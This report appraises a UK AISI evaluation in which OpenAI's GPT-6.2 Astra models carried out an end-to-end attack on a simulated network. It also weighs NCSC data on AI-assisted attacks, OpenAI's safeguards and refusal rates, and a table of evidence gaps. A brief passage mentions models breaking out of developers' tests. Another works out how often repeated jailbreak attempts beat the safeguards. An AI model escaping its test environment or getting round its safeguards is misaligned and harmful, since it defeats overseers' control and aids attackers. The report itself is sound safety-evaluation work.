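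Twelve runs of median length against a security team would take about 185 hours. If the team stopped all 12, the model's true success rate against it could still be as high as 22%. That result would give any one company little assurance, but it would refute the claim that the model usually gets past such a team.

The broad claim also concerns people, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The low cost suggests that computing expenses would stop few criminals. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost about $17,000 in computing. But the version AISI tested had no cyber safeguards, so criminals can't simply buy it.

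Reports of actual attacks are inconclusive. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributes this largely to easily obtained attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. None of the weaknesses being exploited were new.

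So the rise is evidence that attackers find AI useful, but not that they can do what the Astra models did in Zero Energy. Some attackers may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. This summer's real breakouts from developers' tests are also limited evidence, because in most of them the models got in by basic means, as Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

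### What OpenAI did, and what is known of its effect

OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. In its system card of 17 November, it said that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, meet the threshold. AISI's result, published two weeks later, confirmed that rating. The confirmation is useful because it comes from a government institute and doesn't depend on OpenAI's own tests.

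OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it also monitors, through a programme called Daybreak. The model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

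The available figures on these safeguards come from OpenAI's tests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but at Astra's rate, someone making ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI might flag the account before the tenth attempt, and a complete break-in takes far more than one answer.

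There seems to be no public figure for how much misuse the safeguards have prevented. AISI reported no runs with the safeguards on. Such runs would cost little and would show whether the public model can still complete the attack when nobody tries to get around its safeguards. Skilled testers would then need to do further runs in which they do try to get around them.

Vetting can fail because resellers can give access to people OpenAI would have turned away. Blocked users can also switch to other developers' models, but nobody will know how well those models do this task until AISI tests them on Zero Energy, as it expects to. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind in hacking, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between March and June 2027.

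### The completed appraisal

The strength column uses EGAPP's grades.

| Stage | Evidence | Strength | Main gap | Cheapest study that would fill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI's written criterion and AISI's definition of success | Adequate | People can disagree about "novel", "hardened" and "end-to-end" | Outside specialists separately judge the records of the runs against the criterion |
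| Measurement validity, for control of Zero Energy from a foothold | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 completed runs | Convincing | Weaknesses may come from the simulation | Specialists check each weakness the models used |
| Measurement validity, for breaking into hardened networks | The same runs, and Irregular's 86 of 226 challenges | Inadequate | One network, entered from inside | 12 runs from outside, for about $2,000 in computing, then four more networks |
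| Predictive validity, for a model acting alone | Real breakouts from tests, mostly by basic means | Inadequate | No active defenders | 12 runs against a security team, about 185 hours |
| Predictive validity, for criminals using the model | The NCSC's reports of AI-assisted attacks, mostly with other models | Inadequate | Nobody has measured uplift on this task | A trial with about 55 programmers per group, enough to detect a rise in success from 25% to 50% |
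| Utility of acting | Refusal rates in OpenAI's tests | Inadequate | Unknown effect on misuse, and unknown substitutes | Runs of the public version and of the best open-weight model on Zero Energy |
| Effects on other people | Approved users can get broader access through Daybreak | Inadequate | No count of legitimate security work refused | A review of a random sample of refused requests |

### Decisions under the institute's reading and a sceptical one

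AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models could probably do more with better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding them. A sceptic could accept all of AISI's figures and still reject the Critical label, because the models began with a foothold and faced no opposition. AISI's reading is more convincing for the narrow claim about Zero Energy, where the models have shown they can do at least this much. But they might do much worse against defended companies, so the sceptic's case is stronger there.

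Some decisions are justified on either reading. A sceptic might put the chance that these models could break into defended companies at 20%, which is still above the 5% at which restricting a hosted model became better in the earlier high-stakes example. OpenAI is therefore right to keep the safeguards, vetting and monitoring while better tests are under way. Developers should securely isolate such models when testing them without safeguards, and shouldn't publish the parameters of an equally capable model before testing it against active defenders.

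The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organization. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advises them to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. Following this advice is worthwhile even if the sceptic is right about Astra, because criminals are already using weaker models to target old flaws.

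The result doesn't justify withdrawing GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI didn't test the version the public uses. It also doesn't justify restricting OpenAI alone, because no other developer's model has attempted the network. And it doesn't show how likely a company is to be broken into. The case for withdrawal would be much stronger if testers could reliably get the public version to break into a defended network, and if no substitute could do the same.
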